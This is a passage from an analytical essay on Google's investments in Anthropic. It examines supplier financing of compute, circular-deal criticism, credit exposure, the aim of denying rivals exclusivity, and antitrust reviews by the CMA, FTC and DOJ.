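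For most of the period, few shareholders could buy Anthropic shares themselves. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that its ordinary shares had no public market before the offering. Some large investors could still buy privately, as the fund manager Fidelity did when it helped lead the $13 billion round in September 2025. But an ordinary Alphabet shareholder had no easy way to invest in Anthropic except through Alphabet or Amazon, so the objection that shareholders could hedge for themselves has little force against Google's purchases up to the spring of 2026.

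The objection is much stronger against the November purchase. From November 19, anyone with a brokerage account could buy Anthropic on Nasdaq, although first-day buyers could pay well above Google's price. Google's discount is a reason to expect a good return, and a shareholder would welcome it whether or not Gemini was in trouble.

A company may also hedge so that one bad year doesn't force it to abandon good projects, but Alphabet's large cash reserves made that unlikely. Its executives may have felt the risk more sharply than its shareholders did, because most of their careers and much of their pay are tied to Google. Shareholders such as fund managers can spread their money over hundreds of companies.

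## Selling compute to the company one finances

Google's cloud division made the company's first investment in Anthropic in late 2022. The deal reportedly required Anthropic to spend the money, about $300 million, on computing power from that same division, which was trying to catch up with Microsoft and its partner OpenAI. This is supplier financing: a seller gives its customer money, and part of it comes back as purchases. It works in four steps:

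1. Google pays cash for Anthropic shares. It records the shares as an asset, so the payment doesn't reduce its reported profit.
2. Anthropic uses the cash to pay for compute as Google delivers it.
3. Google Cloud records those payments as revenue and subtracts what it spends on chips, buildings and electricity.
4. Google keeps the remainder as profit and still owns the shares.

The condition in the 2022 deal mattered mainly because it decided which cloud provider got Anthropic's business. It had little effect on Anthropic's overall budget. AI developers spend heavily on compute anyway, and Anthropic had already raised more than $700 million elsewhere, so it could spend Google's money on compute and its other funds on salaries.

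### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's current contract requires it to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whatever the source of the money, according to a report on the amended prospectus of November 2 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The minimum was $111.1 billion in the confidential draft and about $114.5 billion in the October prospectus. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in the draft (quoted in CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). Anthropic can leave early only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

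Spread evenly, the minimum is about $16.5 billion a year, or 13% of Google Cloud's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Zinner explains that Google is only one of the providers, and that the final bill depends on prices and on how much capacity they deliver.

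If Google is acting as a supplier financing its customer, its investments and Anthropic's orders should come together. In March 2026, the two companies signed both the cloud contract and the agreement under which Google invested $10 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Google's cloud backlog, contracted work not yet recorded as revenue, nearly doubled that quarter to more than $460 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

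The link between Google's investment and its compute sales was much weaker in October 2025, when Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The only Google investment on record from around that time is the planned $750 million loan. Google could evidently win a large order without buying a similar amount of Anthropic's shares.

Google earns a smaller income from reselling Claude. Customers bought about $2.16 billion of Claude through Amazon's and Google's platforms in 2025, and Anthropic paid the platforms roughly $351 million in fees. Reuters calculated this as about 16 cents per dollar in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). It did not separate Google's fees from Amazon's, so Google's rate could be higher or lower. Even the full $351 million would be about 2% of the compute contract's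 average annual value. Google also doesn't need to own shares to earn such fees, since it offers other companies' models on the same platform.

### How far the sales reduce the price of the shares

Suppose Google buys $10 billion of Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends all the money on Google's compute. At an assumed profit margin of 40%, Google spends $6 billion to supply the compute and earns a $4 billion profit. The $10 billion of shares therefore has a net cost to Google of $6 billion, so the shares could lose 40% of their value before Google lost money on the arrangement.

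In general, the net price is I − mC, where I is the investment and mC is the profit on the extra sales, as in the break-even condition. The calculation changes if Anthropic would have placed some of the orders anyway, or if Google could have sold the same capacity to someone else.

| What would have happened without the investment | Extra profit | Net price of $10 billion of shares |
|---|---|---|
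| Anthropic buys nothing from Google, and the capacity stays unsold | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Anthropic buys half as much, and the rest stays unsold | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Another customer takes all the capacity for $9 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Another customer takes it all for $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion |
| Anthropic buys the full amount anyway | $0 | $10 billion |

A 40% margin is somewhat generous. Google Cloud's overall margin was 36% in the third quarter of 2026, and Alphabet's managers expect sales of TPU systems to put pressure on it in the short term, according to a summary of the July call in Alphabet's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Google also pays for the shares immediately but will earn the profit over several years.

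The first two rows of the table fit the 2022 deal best. Anthropic was small and had not yet released Claude to the public, so a conditional investment of a few hundred million dollars could determine where it trained its models.

The last row is closer to the truth for Google's purchase in November 2026. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay its compute bills without another $10 billion from Google. It also had good reason to keep buying compute, since its prospectus described it as "compute-constrained", with more customer demand than it could serve, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The contract already obliged it to spend the minimum. Google may have had other reasons to buy those shares, but the purchase can't have won it much new business.

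The agreements of March 2026 are harder to judge. Anthropic would have bought a lot of compute anyway, but it could have bought more from Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX and less from Google. The investment may have shifted part of the order to Google, but nobody outside the negotiations knows how much.

### Kurian's reasons for selling to a rival

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* (April 2026), the interviewer asked whether Google still wins if Anthropic takes deals from Gemini. Kurian answered that Google earns money from many layers of its technology, that renting TPUs to other AI developers helps pay for Google's own research, and that "we don't see it as a zero sum."

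He also gave two reasons why outside sales make Google's own computing cheaper. People mostly use chatbots while they are awake, so chips that served only Google's products would sit idle for part of the day, and Google can rent that time to others. Google also makes more TPUs when it sells to outsiders, which gets it better terms from suppliers and lowers the cost of each chip.

Invented figures can illustrate the effect of volume. Suppose that designing a generation of chips costs $2 billion and making each chip costs $6,000. If Google makes one million chips for itself, each costs $8,000 including design. If it makes two million and sells half, each costs $7,000, and Google saves $1 billion on the million it keeps. Better terms from suppliers would add to that saving.

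Kurian's job is to sell compute, so he has an interest in describing these sales as good for all of Google. But the argument about volume is sound, and Anthropic's orders are large enough to matter. In April 2026, Google and Broadcom, the chip company that works with it on TPUs, agreed to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic inks deal with Google, Broadcom to secure AI chips*. The million-TPU deal of 2025 was expected to bring well over one gigawatt online during 2026.

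The argument about idle chips fits Anthropic less well. Kurian was describing short-term rentals of spare capacity, whereas Anthropic has committed to more than seven years. Claude's business customers also work mostly by day. But at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and much of that work can run at night.

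Both arguments explain why Google sells TPUs to Anthropic. They explain the investment only if Anthropic would otherwise have bought fewer of them.

### Why finance a customer during a shortage

Suppliers normally finance customers when they have too few buyers, but Google has more buyers than it can serve. In July, Pichai told analysts on Alphabet's earnings call that the company was still "supply-constrained" (Alphabet, 2026). In October, Kurian reported more than 100 significant TPU customers, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026).

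Google also rents compute from others. It agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in all. Alphabet's managers said in July that they use such outside capacity to serve large customers, accepting a high cost now for a better return later. Google therefore doesn't seem to need to pay customers to order its compute. If another customer would have bought Anthropic's capacity at the same price, Google gets no discount on its Anthropic shares by selling that capacity to Anthropic.

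Kurian told Stratechery that there is "always a shortage", but called it too simple to assume that compute given to one user must come from another. Google has begun to place TPUs in other companies' data centers, where it doesn't have to pay for the whole installation. These sales let it supply more customers than its own budget for buildings would allow, although they still draw on the same total supply of chips.

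A better reply is that a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand in 2031. Google has to order chips and sign leases years before it can use them. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of September 2026. Some of those leases run for 26 years. Most customers can buy less next year, but Anthropic owes its minimum until July 2033, which gives Google some protection if it has built too much.

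The protection is limited, because $16.5 billion a year is about a twelfth of the $195 billion to $205 billion that Alphabet expected to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Google said in July that most of its contract backlog came from "a broad mix of customers", according to The Business Times' *Alphabet hikes spending outlook in race to build AI data centres*. By September the backlog had reached $567.7 billion, and the Anthropic minimum equalled about a fifth of it.

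Google may also have wanted a well-known outside user to establish TPUs as an alternative to Nvidia's chips. Choosing an AI chip is riskier when its manufacturer is the only large user. Google quickly advertised Anthropic's choice. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία δεκάδων δισεκατομμυρίων μεταξύ Anthropic και Google για υποδομή ΤΝ* (2025) reported that Kurian presented the 2025 order as evidence that TPUs are good value for their price, and the company mentioned the million TPUs to investors in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025).

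Google has since found TPU customers in finance, energy and government research, though no one can tell how many came because of Anthropic. Anthropic's use of TPUs is a qualified endorsement, since it also runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and AMD. Google's wish to prove that outsiders can use TPUs explains its investments up to 2025 better than the latest one, because it now has more than 100 significant customers and no longer needs Anthropic as proof.

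The shortage may even have reversed ordinary supplier financing, in which the seller gives the customer good terms to win an order. When compute is scarce, the customer may have to offer something extra to get it. Anthropic may have sold Google shares at a low price in April to get compute ahead of other customers. At the valuation of more than $800 billion that other investors were reportedly considering, the same shares would have cost about $23 billion. This explanation fits the shortage much better than the idea that Google had to finance Anthropic to win its business.

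### The "circular deal" criticism

Critics of circular deals argue that AI companies and their suppliers pass the same money back and forth, making demand look stronger than it is. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) applies this criticism to Google and Amazon. He argues that their investments helped Anthropic buy compute from them, both directly, by providing cash, and indirectly, by encouraging other investors to trust Anthropic. Baker is concerned that a substantial part of the money Anthropic spends with the two companies came from them in one of these ways, though he doesn't object to investing in a promising customer as such.

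Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, goes further and calls the demand for compute "partly manufactured". If a cloud provider pays in advance for a startup's computing, the startup's usage is real, but it doesn't show what the startup would have bought with its own money. Governments may then subsidize power plants and data centers based on misleading figures. Lee's main example is Microsoft's funding of OpenAI. She adds that in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission reported similar patterns in Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic, including commitments by AI developers to spend investors' money on the investors' own clouds.

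Amodei defended such deals in December 2025. "One player has capital and has an interest, because they're selling the chips," he said, as quoted in Alberto's *How the AI Industry Runs on Its Own Money*. He argued that the other player is confident it will have the revenue to pay later. This is a fair description of supplier financing, which depends on that revenue arriving.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and took in $1.16 billion of revenue, so investors had to cover at least half of the compute bill. Google had invested another $1 billion early that year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and took in $17.0 billion of revenue. The criticism described Anthropic well in 2025, but it is much weaker now that the company's revenue exceeds its compute spending.

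Even the full $40 billion that Google offered in April 2026 would cover only a third of the minimum in the present contract, and Anthropic would have to find the rest elsewhere. Alberto's article of May 2026 makes the arrangement look more circular, because it describes $30 billion of Google's promised money as compute credits, which Anthropic could spend only with Google. But according to Zinner, Anthropic's prospectus describes financing that the company can request if it meets certain conditions, and Google paid for its $10 billion of shares at the listing like any other buyer.

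Baker's indirect effect is harder to measure. Google's early support may have persuaded other investors to fund Anthropic, and some of their money then went to Google for compute. But those investors were risking their own money, and they could see Anthropic's sales.

Alphabet also reports the rising value of its Anthropic shares as profit. Baker estimates that Alphabet's stock traded at about 15 times annual earnings in November 2026, but about 20 times if earnings exclude gains on shares it holds. A shareholder who looks only at the first number will think Alphabet is cheaper than it is. Google's sales to Anthropic are still real, because Anthropic uses the compute. The more serious danger is that one bad year for Anthropic would hurt Google in several ways at once.

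### What Google loses if Anthropic cannot pay

Anthropic can pay its compute bills for now. Its compute and infrastructure commitments for the 12 months after September 2026 totaled $69.8 billion, a little over half of the cash and short-term investments it held even before its public offering.

The later years are less certain. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers were contractually bound to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

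If Anthropic paid Google evenly until the end of 2028 and then stopped, Google would have received about $45 billion of the $121.3 billion, leaving $76 billion unpaid. Google would keep the chips and buildings, so it would lose only what it couldn't recover by using them or renting them to someone else. If other customers paid half the price, Google would lose about $38 billion of revenue, more than it has invested in Anthropic. In a compute shortage like the one in 2026, it might lose almost nothing.

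But Anthropic is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, and then Google would struggle to find other customers for the compute. Alphabet warned in the risk factors section of its annual report for 2025 that it might have "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy" if customers or partners didn't pay or the industry declined.

Google has also guaranteed payments for buildings that it doesn't own. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was leasing TPUs at five American data centers with the help of $35 billion in financing from the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The Straits Times reprinted the article as *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic*, with the sum in Singapore dollars. Fluidstack, a company that rents out AI computing power, leases the buildings. Google has agreed to cover the lease payments if Fluidstack defaults once the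 data centers are running. This is a form of supplier financing that requires no cash from Google at the start. Lenders put up the money because they trust Google's credit, and part of that money pays for Google's chips.

Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion of debt on the TPU chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Google instead guarantees the leases on the buildings, whose developers had raised more than $15 billion in bonds by June.

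*Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet's guarantees for other companies' data center leases reached $48.0 billion at the end of September 2026, nearly three times the figure nine months earlier. Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion in guarantees. It doesn't name the tenants, so the share that depends on Anthropic is unknown. If a tenant defaults, Google can use the building itself or sublet it, which would be worth much more when data centers are scarce than when demand is weak.

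Alphabet expects to pay very little under these guarantees. In the summer, it recorded a liability of $815 million, about 2% of its maximum exposure of $43.8 billion, according to Barchart's *Google Piles On Off-Balance-Sheet Risk to Fuel Its AI Chip Push*. It also received rights to buy shares in some of the developers, including roughly 14% of TeraWulf, which is building two of the five data centers.

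Suppliers that finance a struggling customer often end up lending it more, because refusing would cost them the earlier loans and future sales. Google has some protection because it can postpone the part of its remaining financing that depends on Anthropic's revenue. It would still have a strong reason to help voluntarily, with $121.3 billion of sales and a large stake in Anthropic at risk.

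## Preventing another cloud provider from having Anthropic to itself

Anthropic could have bought all its compute from Amazon. If it had also let only Amazon offer Claude to cloud customers, Google would have lost a very large buyer of TPUs and a product its own customers want. Google may have invested partly to prevent this.

A cloud provider has exclusivity when it alone supplies a developer's compute or sells its models. To get exclusivity, a provider has to persuade the developer to give up other suppliers. Denying it to a rival takes much less, because the provider only needs a lasting right to supply some of the compute and resell the models. Preventing a rival from buying the developer outright is a separate aim that requires voting rights, a veto or a right to match the rival's offer.

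The reported terms of Google's investment are consistent with an aim of preventing another cloud provider from having exclusive access to Anthropic. Anthropic buys compute from Google's competitors and sells Claude through them, and Google has no vote it could use to oppose a takeover.

### Microsoft's early hold on OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest several billion dollars more, and its cloud service, Azure, remained the only one running OpenAI's research and products. Businesses could buy OpenAI's models from OpenAI or through Azure, but not through Google's or Amazon's cloud.

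Microsoft's hold on OpenAI loosened as OpenAI needed more compute than one supplier could easily provide. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the work before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Within days OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of compute from Amazon. By April 2026 Amazon was also offering OpenAI's models on Bedrock, its platform for AI models, according to EarningsBeat.

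Microsoft got exclusivity when OpenAI was small and short of money. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2022 and 2023, so Google had good reason to worry that Anthropic would give another provider the same terms. By 2026 Anthropic had plenty of cash and needed more compute than any single supplier was likely to deliver.

### What Google stood to lose

If another cloud provider had Claude exclusively, Google could have lost much more than the fee it earns on Claude. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year with Google Cloud, including $1 million on Claude. At the average rate of 16 cents per dollar that Reuters calculated for Google and Amazon together, Google's fee is $160,000. If Claude became available only through Amazon and the company moved everything there, Google would also lose its profit on the other $9 million. At Google Cloud's recent margin of 36%, that profit is about $3.2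 million, or 20 times the fee.

Many businesses do buy Claude through a cloud provider. Sales through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, which cited the prospectus. But the rest came from elsewhere, including direct sales, so the example overstates the danger. A Google Cloud customer who wanted Claude could have bought it from Anthropic and left everything else where it was. Moving a company's data and software to another cloud is expensive, and few companies would do it for one model.

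### Whether Google followed its rivals

If Google was trying to keep Amazon from having Anthropic to itself, it would probably have invested soon after Amazon did, or just before Amazon could close a deal.

| Google's commitment | Latest known deal with a rival cloud provider | Gap | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $300 million, late 2022 | None | – | Weak, unless Google was acting early |
| $2 billion, October 2023 | Amazon, up to $4 billion, September 2023 | About a month | Good |
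| $1 billion, January 2025 | Amazon, $4 billion, November 2024 | About two months | Fair |
| $10 billion and up to $30 billion more, signed in March 2026 | Microsoft, cloud contract, November 2025 | About four months | Weak |

Google's October 2023 investment fits this motive best. Its 2022 deal had reportedly brought it Anthropic's compute business, but Amazon then offered Anthropic far more money. In return, Anthropic promised to run its AI mainly on Amazon's cloud and to buy thousands of Amazon's own chips for training, according to Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic*. Amazon and its customers also got preferred access to Anthropic's technology. Google risked losing the customer it had paid for, and it committed $2 billion about a month after Amazon's deal.

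But Anthropic had promised to use Amazon "mainly", not exclusively, before Google committed the $2 billion, so that money can't explain why Amazon's contract left room for a second supplier. It may explain why Google remained that supplier. Engineers have to adapt a model's software to each kind of chip, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that moving work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", as Hindustan Times quotes it. A developer that stops using one supplier's chips for a few years can become dependent on the remaining supplier without signing an exclusive contract.

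Google's motive for investing $1 billion in January 2025 is less clear. It may have been responding to Amazon, which had invested $4 billion two months earlier. But according to Libertatea's *Google investește un miliard de dolari în compania de inteligență artificială Anthropic*, Anthropic was also in advanced talks to raise $2 billion from other investors at a valuation of $60 billion, so Google may simply have invested because Anthropic was raising money.

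Google signed its agreement to invest in Anthropic in March 2026, before Amazon signed its own in April, according to Zinner's account of the prospectus. The companies announced the deals in the opposite order, which made Google appear to be responding to Amazon. Axios noted that Google's announcement on April 24 came days after Amazon had announced $5 billion and the possibility of $20 billion more.

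Alphabet's accounts support the earlier date. Alphabet (2026) reported in its first-quarter filing that by March 31 it had committed $10 billion to a private investment, plus $30 billion that depended on operational and financial milestones through 2030. Three months earlier, it had no outstanding milestone-based commitments. Alphabet does not name the company, but both sums match the deal it announced for Anthropic in April, so Google had promised the full $40 billion before Amazon signed anything.

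Google may still have known in March that Anthropic was negotiating with Amazon, and hurried to sign first. If so, it would presumably have tried to limit what Amazon could get. Yet in April, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The dates are at least as consistent with Amazon responding to Google as with Google responding to Amazon.

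By then, Amazon was also unlikely to get exclusivity, because it would have had to remove Google and Microsoft, which both had signed contracts with Anthropic. Microsoft had signed its cloud contract in November 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic advertised Claude as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

Suppose, for illustration, that Amazon's exclusivity would have cost Google $10 billion in profit. Google's $2 billion investment in 2023 would then have been worthwhile, even if the shares became worthless, if it cut the chance of exclusivity by at least 20 percentage points. A cut that large is believable because Anthropic was a young company that needed money. If the chance had fallen to 5% by 2026, eliminating it would have been worth $20 billion only if exclusivity would have cost Google at least $400 billion. Google must therefore have had other reasons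 for most of what it paid in 2026.

### What the shares can block

Google's shares give it almost no power to stop Anthropic from choosing a single supplier. The shares carry no votes, so Google has no say over which cloud contracts Anthropic signs and can't prevent it from issuing new shares to Amazon. Amazon already holds slightly more of Anthropic than Google does. Amazon could raise its share from 14.7% to 23.8% by converting all its remaining notes, according to Infobae, although it has chosen to stay within its ownership cap for now.

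Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally lets even non-voting shareholders vote as a class on changes to the company's charter that would damage that class's rights. Google holds 31.6% of the non-voting class and Amazon 33.9%, so they could defeat such a change together but not alone. This protects the value of their shares but does not affect who supplies Anthropic's compute.

Google could not veto a takeover either. A buyer would have to persuade the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who together control Anthropic. Google could refuse to sell its own shares, which would be a nuisance to a buyer who wanted all of Anthropic. But the founders and the trust are a much bigger obstacle, and would be even if Google had never invested. Preventing a takeover is therefore a poor explanation for the size of Google's stake.

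The compute contract protects Google far better than the shares do, because it makes leaving Google very expensive for Anthropic. Even if Amazon took over all of Anthropic's computing, Anthropic would still owe Google the minimum in its contract, which runs until July 2033. Amazon has the same kind of protection against Google, with a minimum of $110 billion through April 2036, or about $11 billion a year.

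Google could have obtained that contract without buying shares, but the two companies signed both agreements in the same month, and one may have helped to secure the other. Amazon's terms link investment and computing more openly. Zinner reports that Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. This seems to conflict with Amazon's statement to Fortune (2026) that its investment is separate from its commercial relationship with Anthropic. Amazon is using its money to secure a larger part of Anthropic's computing, but it has not required Anthropic to drop Google.

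A cloud provider would want such terms even if it didn't fear a rival's exclusivity. The New York Times observed that the investments had helped Google secure demand for its growing cloud business, in an article DT Next reprinted as *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*. The terms alone don't show how far Google wanted to sell more compute and how far it wanted to keep Amazon from selling Anthropic all of its compute.

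### Anthropic's own interest in several suppliers

Anthropic had strong reasons to avoid exclusivity whatever Google did, most obviously its need for computing capacity. When it announced its TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom on April 6, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said the chips would help it serve "extraordinary demand from customers worldwide". The following month it listed new agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX in a funding statement published by GIC, a Singaporean state fund that has invested in Anthropic. Those deals gave it access to Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia's processors. Amazon and Google each promised about 5 gigawatts, so Anthropic would have lost a large part of its planned growth if it had dropped either.

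Using several kinds of chips creates extra work for Anthropic's engineers, who have to make Claude run well on each. Anthropic has accepted this work for years instead of settling on one kind, which would be simpler. This suggests that it values the alternatives highly.

Having several suppliers also gives Anthropic bargaining power. Its prospectus, as quoted by Reuters, warns that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". Amazon and Google both sell competing models, and either might put its own needs first in a shortage. Anthropic can resist this better if it can move some of its work elsewhere. When news of its talks with Google about TPUs broke in October 2025, Google's shares rose more than 3.5% in late trading while Amazon's fell about 2%, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic и Google водят преговори за облачна сделка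 за милиарди долари*. Investors seem to have seen the two companies as competing for the same business, though one day's prices are weak evidence.

Anthropic has been careful not to alienate Amazon. It still called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in the May 2026 statement, although its minimum commitment to Google is larger and runs for fewer years. Anthropic gives up little by using the label, which lets both suppliers believe they have a special position.

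The TPU order of October 2025, which came without a Google investment of similar size, is the best evidence that Anthropic wanted a second supplier for its own reasons. But it tells us more about what Google's investment achieved than about why Google made it. In 2023, Google's executives had just seen Microsoft benefit from an exclusive deal with OpenAI, and they couldn't be sure that Anthropic would refuse a similar offer from Amazon. They could reasonably have paid $2 billion to guard against such a deal, even if Anthropic would have kept Google as a supplier anyway. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, did not mention this motive when he explained why Google sells to Anthropic, but he would have had little reason to, since regulators were already interested in exclusive terms between cloud providers and AI developers.

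## Antitrust: a minority stake in place of a purchase

When Google first invested in Anthropic in late 2022, it was already defending a lawsuit that the US Department of Justice and 11 states had filed in October 2020, accusing it of illegally monopolizing internet search. Buying a promising AI developer could have led to a second legal challenge from the government.

Antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and anticompetitive mergers, could explain why Google took a minority stake without voting rights, since a takeover would have brought in regulators. It could also explain why Google invested at all, if a healthy Anthropic helps Google persuade judges that it faces strong rivals.

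Fear of regulators may explain why Google owns about 14% of Anthropic instead of all of it. But if Google had only wanted to avoid legal trouble, it would have bought nothing, so explaining why it invested at all requires different evidence.

### Why the shares carry no votes

American law gives investors reasons to avoid voting shares and board seats. A company must notify the government and wait before it buys a large amount of another company's voting stock, but generally not before it buys non-voting shares. The threshold in 2025 was $126.4 million, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), and every known Google investment in Anthropic was larger than that. Another law generally bars anyone from being a director of two competing companies, which would make a Google seat on Anthropic's board awkward.

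Google and Anthropic signed the first version of their agreement on Google's rights in October 2022, and regulators did not begin examining the partnership until 2024. The Next Web concluded in April 2026 that Google had almost certainly designed its ownership cap and lack of a board seat with recent antitrust inquiries in mind, but these dates make that doubtful for the basic form of the deal. The search lawsuit was already a reason for caution in 2022. The cap gives regulators little assurance, because Google can waive it.

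Google has avoided buying other AI developers too. In August 2024, it hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed its technology instead of buying it. But in March 2025, Google agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud security company, for $32 billion, and American antitrust officials let the deal proceed. Google was evidently willing to face a merger review to buy a large company that did not compete with Gemini.

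Anthropic had its own reasons to withhold voting rights from Google. It gave Amazon non-voting shares as well, which suggests that it wanted to keep large technology companies from controlling it. This evidence is only moderately strong, because Amazon had its own antitrust problems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, sued Amazon for monopolization in September 2023, one day after it announced its first investment in Anthropic. Still, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to run a company their own way, and they would probably have refused to sell control to Google even if no regulator had objected. Antitrust law probably made Google more willing to accept terms that Anthropic wanted anyway.

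### The British test of influence

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments on the partnership in July 2024, opened a formal inquiry on October 24 and closed it on November 19, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). The CMA decided that it had no power to review the deal.

The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if two businesses have "ceased to be distinct" and the deal meets a test of size in Britain. This can happen without a takeover, because the lowest level of control that counts is "material influence". The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes this as the ability to affect how the other company manages its business, including its strategy and commercial aims. The CMA looked for this influence in Google's rights as a shareholder, its role as a supplier and funder, and the two companies'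 internal documents.

Google had no shareholder vote and no board seat, but it had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such a right could contribute to influence, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google when setting its commercial policy. It redacted two of Google's other rights from the published decision, so outsiders can't judge how much they matter.

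Google provided compute and sold Claude to its cloud customers. But Anthropic used Amazon as its main cloud provider, sold Claude through several channels and raised money from many investors. Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters. None of their agreements on compute, distribution or funding let Google influence Anthropic's policy, for example by requiring Google's consent to a decision.

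The CMA read confidential contracts and internal documents, so its decision is strong evidence that Google did not control Anthropic in 2024. The decision also shows that the form of the deal was useful, because the CMA would have had a much better case for reviewing it if Google had had voting rights or a board seat.

The CMA never reached the question of whether the partnership harmed competition, and its decision covers only the partnership "in its current form". Google has since invested more than ten times what it had put in by the time of the decision, and Anthropic has promised to buy more than $110 billion of compute from Google. The CMA recognizes that an investor can gain influence over a company that depends on its money, for example by threatening to withdraw a loan.

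Anthropic was also too small in 2024 to meet the revenue test, which then required more than £70 million in British sales. It would probably pass that threshold today if Britain accounted for just 0.3% of its sales. A new inquiry would therefore depend mainly on whether Google had gained material influence.

### What the American study found

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They made no finding about whether anyone had broken the law. To protect business secrets, they described most of the internal documents without naming the company that wrote them.

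In these anonymous documents, one cloud provider put the chance of a large cloud spending commitment first in a list of strategic reasons for its partnership. At least one saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. The documents support the explanations based on selling compute and preventing exclusivity, but they may have come from Amazon or Microsoft rather than Google. More specific public figures show that Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than Google had invested by then.

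The staff also found that at least some of the companies had considered whether a cloud provider might buy its AI partner outright, though others were less receptive. For some of them, a minority stake could therefore have been a first step toward a purchase. There is no public evidence that Google planned this.

Much of the study concerns the information cloud providers get from their AI partners. One provider saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner. At least one could use the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that cloud providers have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to Hindustan Times. A competitor could use such information to set its own prices even if its shares carried no votes.

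Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that partnerships like these could lock developers in and reveal sensitive information (FTC press release, 2025). Two commissioners dissented from part of the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson replaced Khan as chair a few days later.

The political risk continued after the change of leadership. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden have sent letters questioning Google's relationship with Anthropic, and Anthropic warned in its 2026 prospectus that its ties to the cloud providers had attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

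### The attempt to make Google sell

The search case came closest to ending Google's investment. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying phone makers and browser developers to make Google their default search engine. The court then had to choose remedies.

In November 2024, the Department of Justice and the states asked Mehta to make Google sell any interest in a company that controlled an "AI Product", according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). The government meant this to cover Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report repeated in PYMNTS's *DOJ Proposal in Antitrust Case Aims to Undo Google-Anthropic Partnership*. Government lawyers feared that Google would use AI to preserve its dominance in search. Google replied that the proposed remedies could "chill"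 its investment in AI, according to Verdict.

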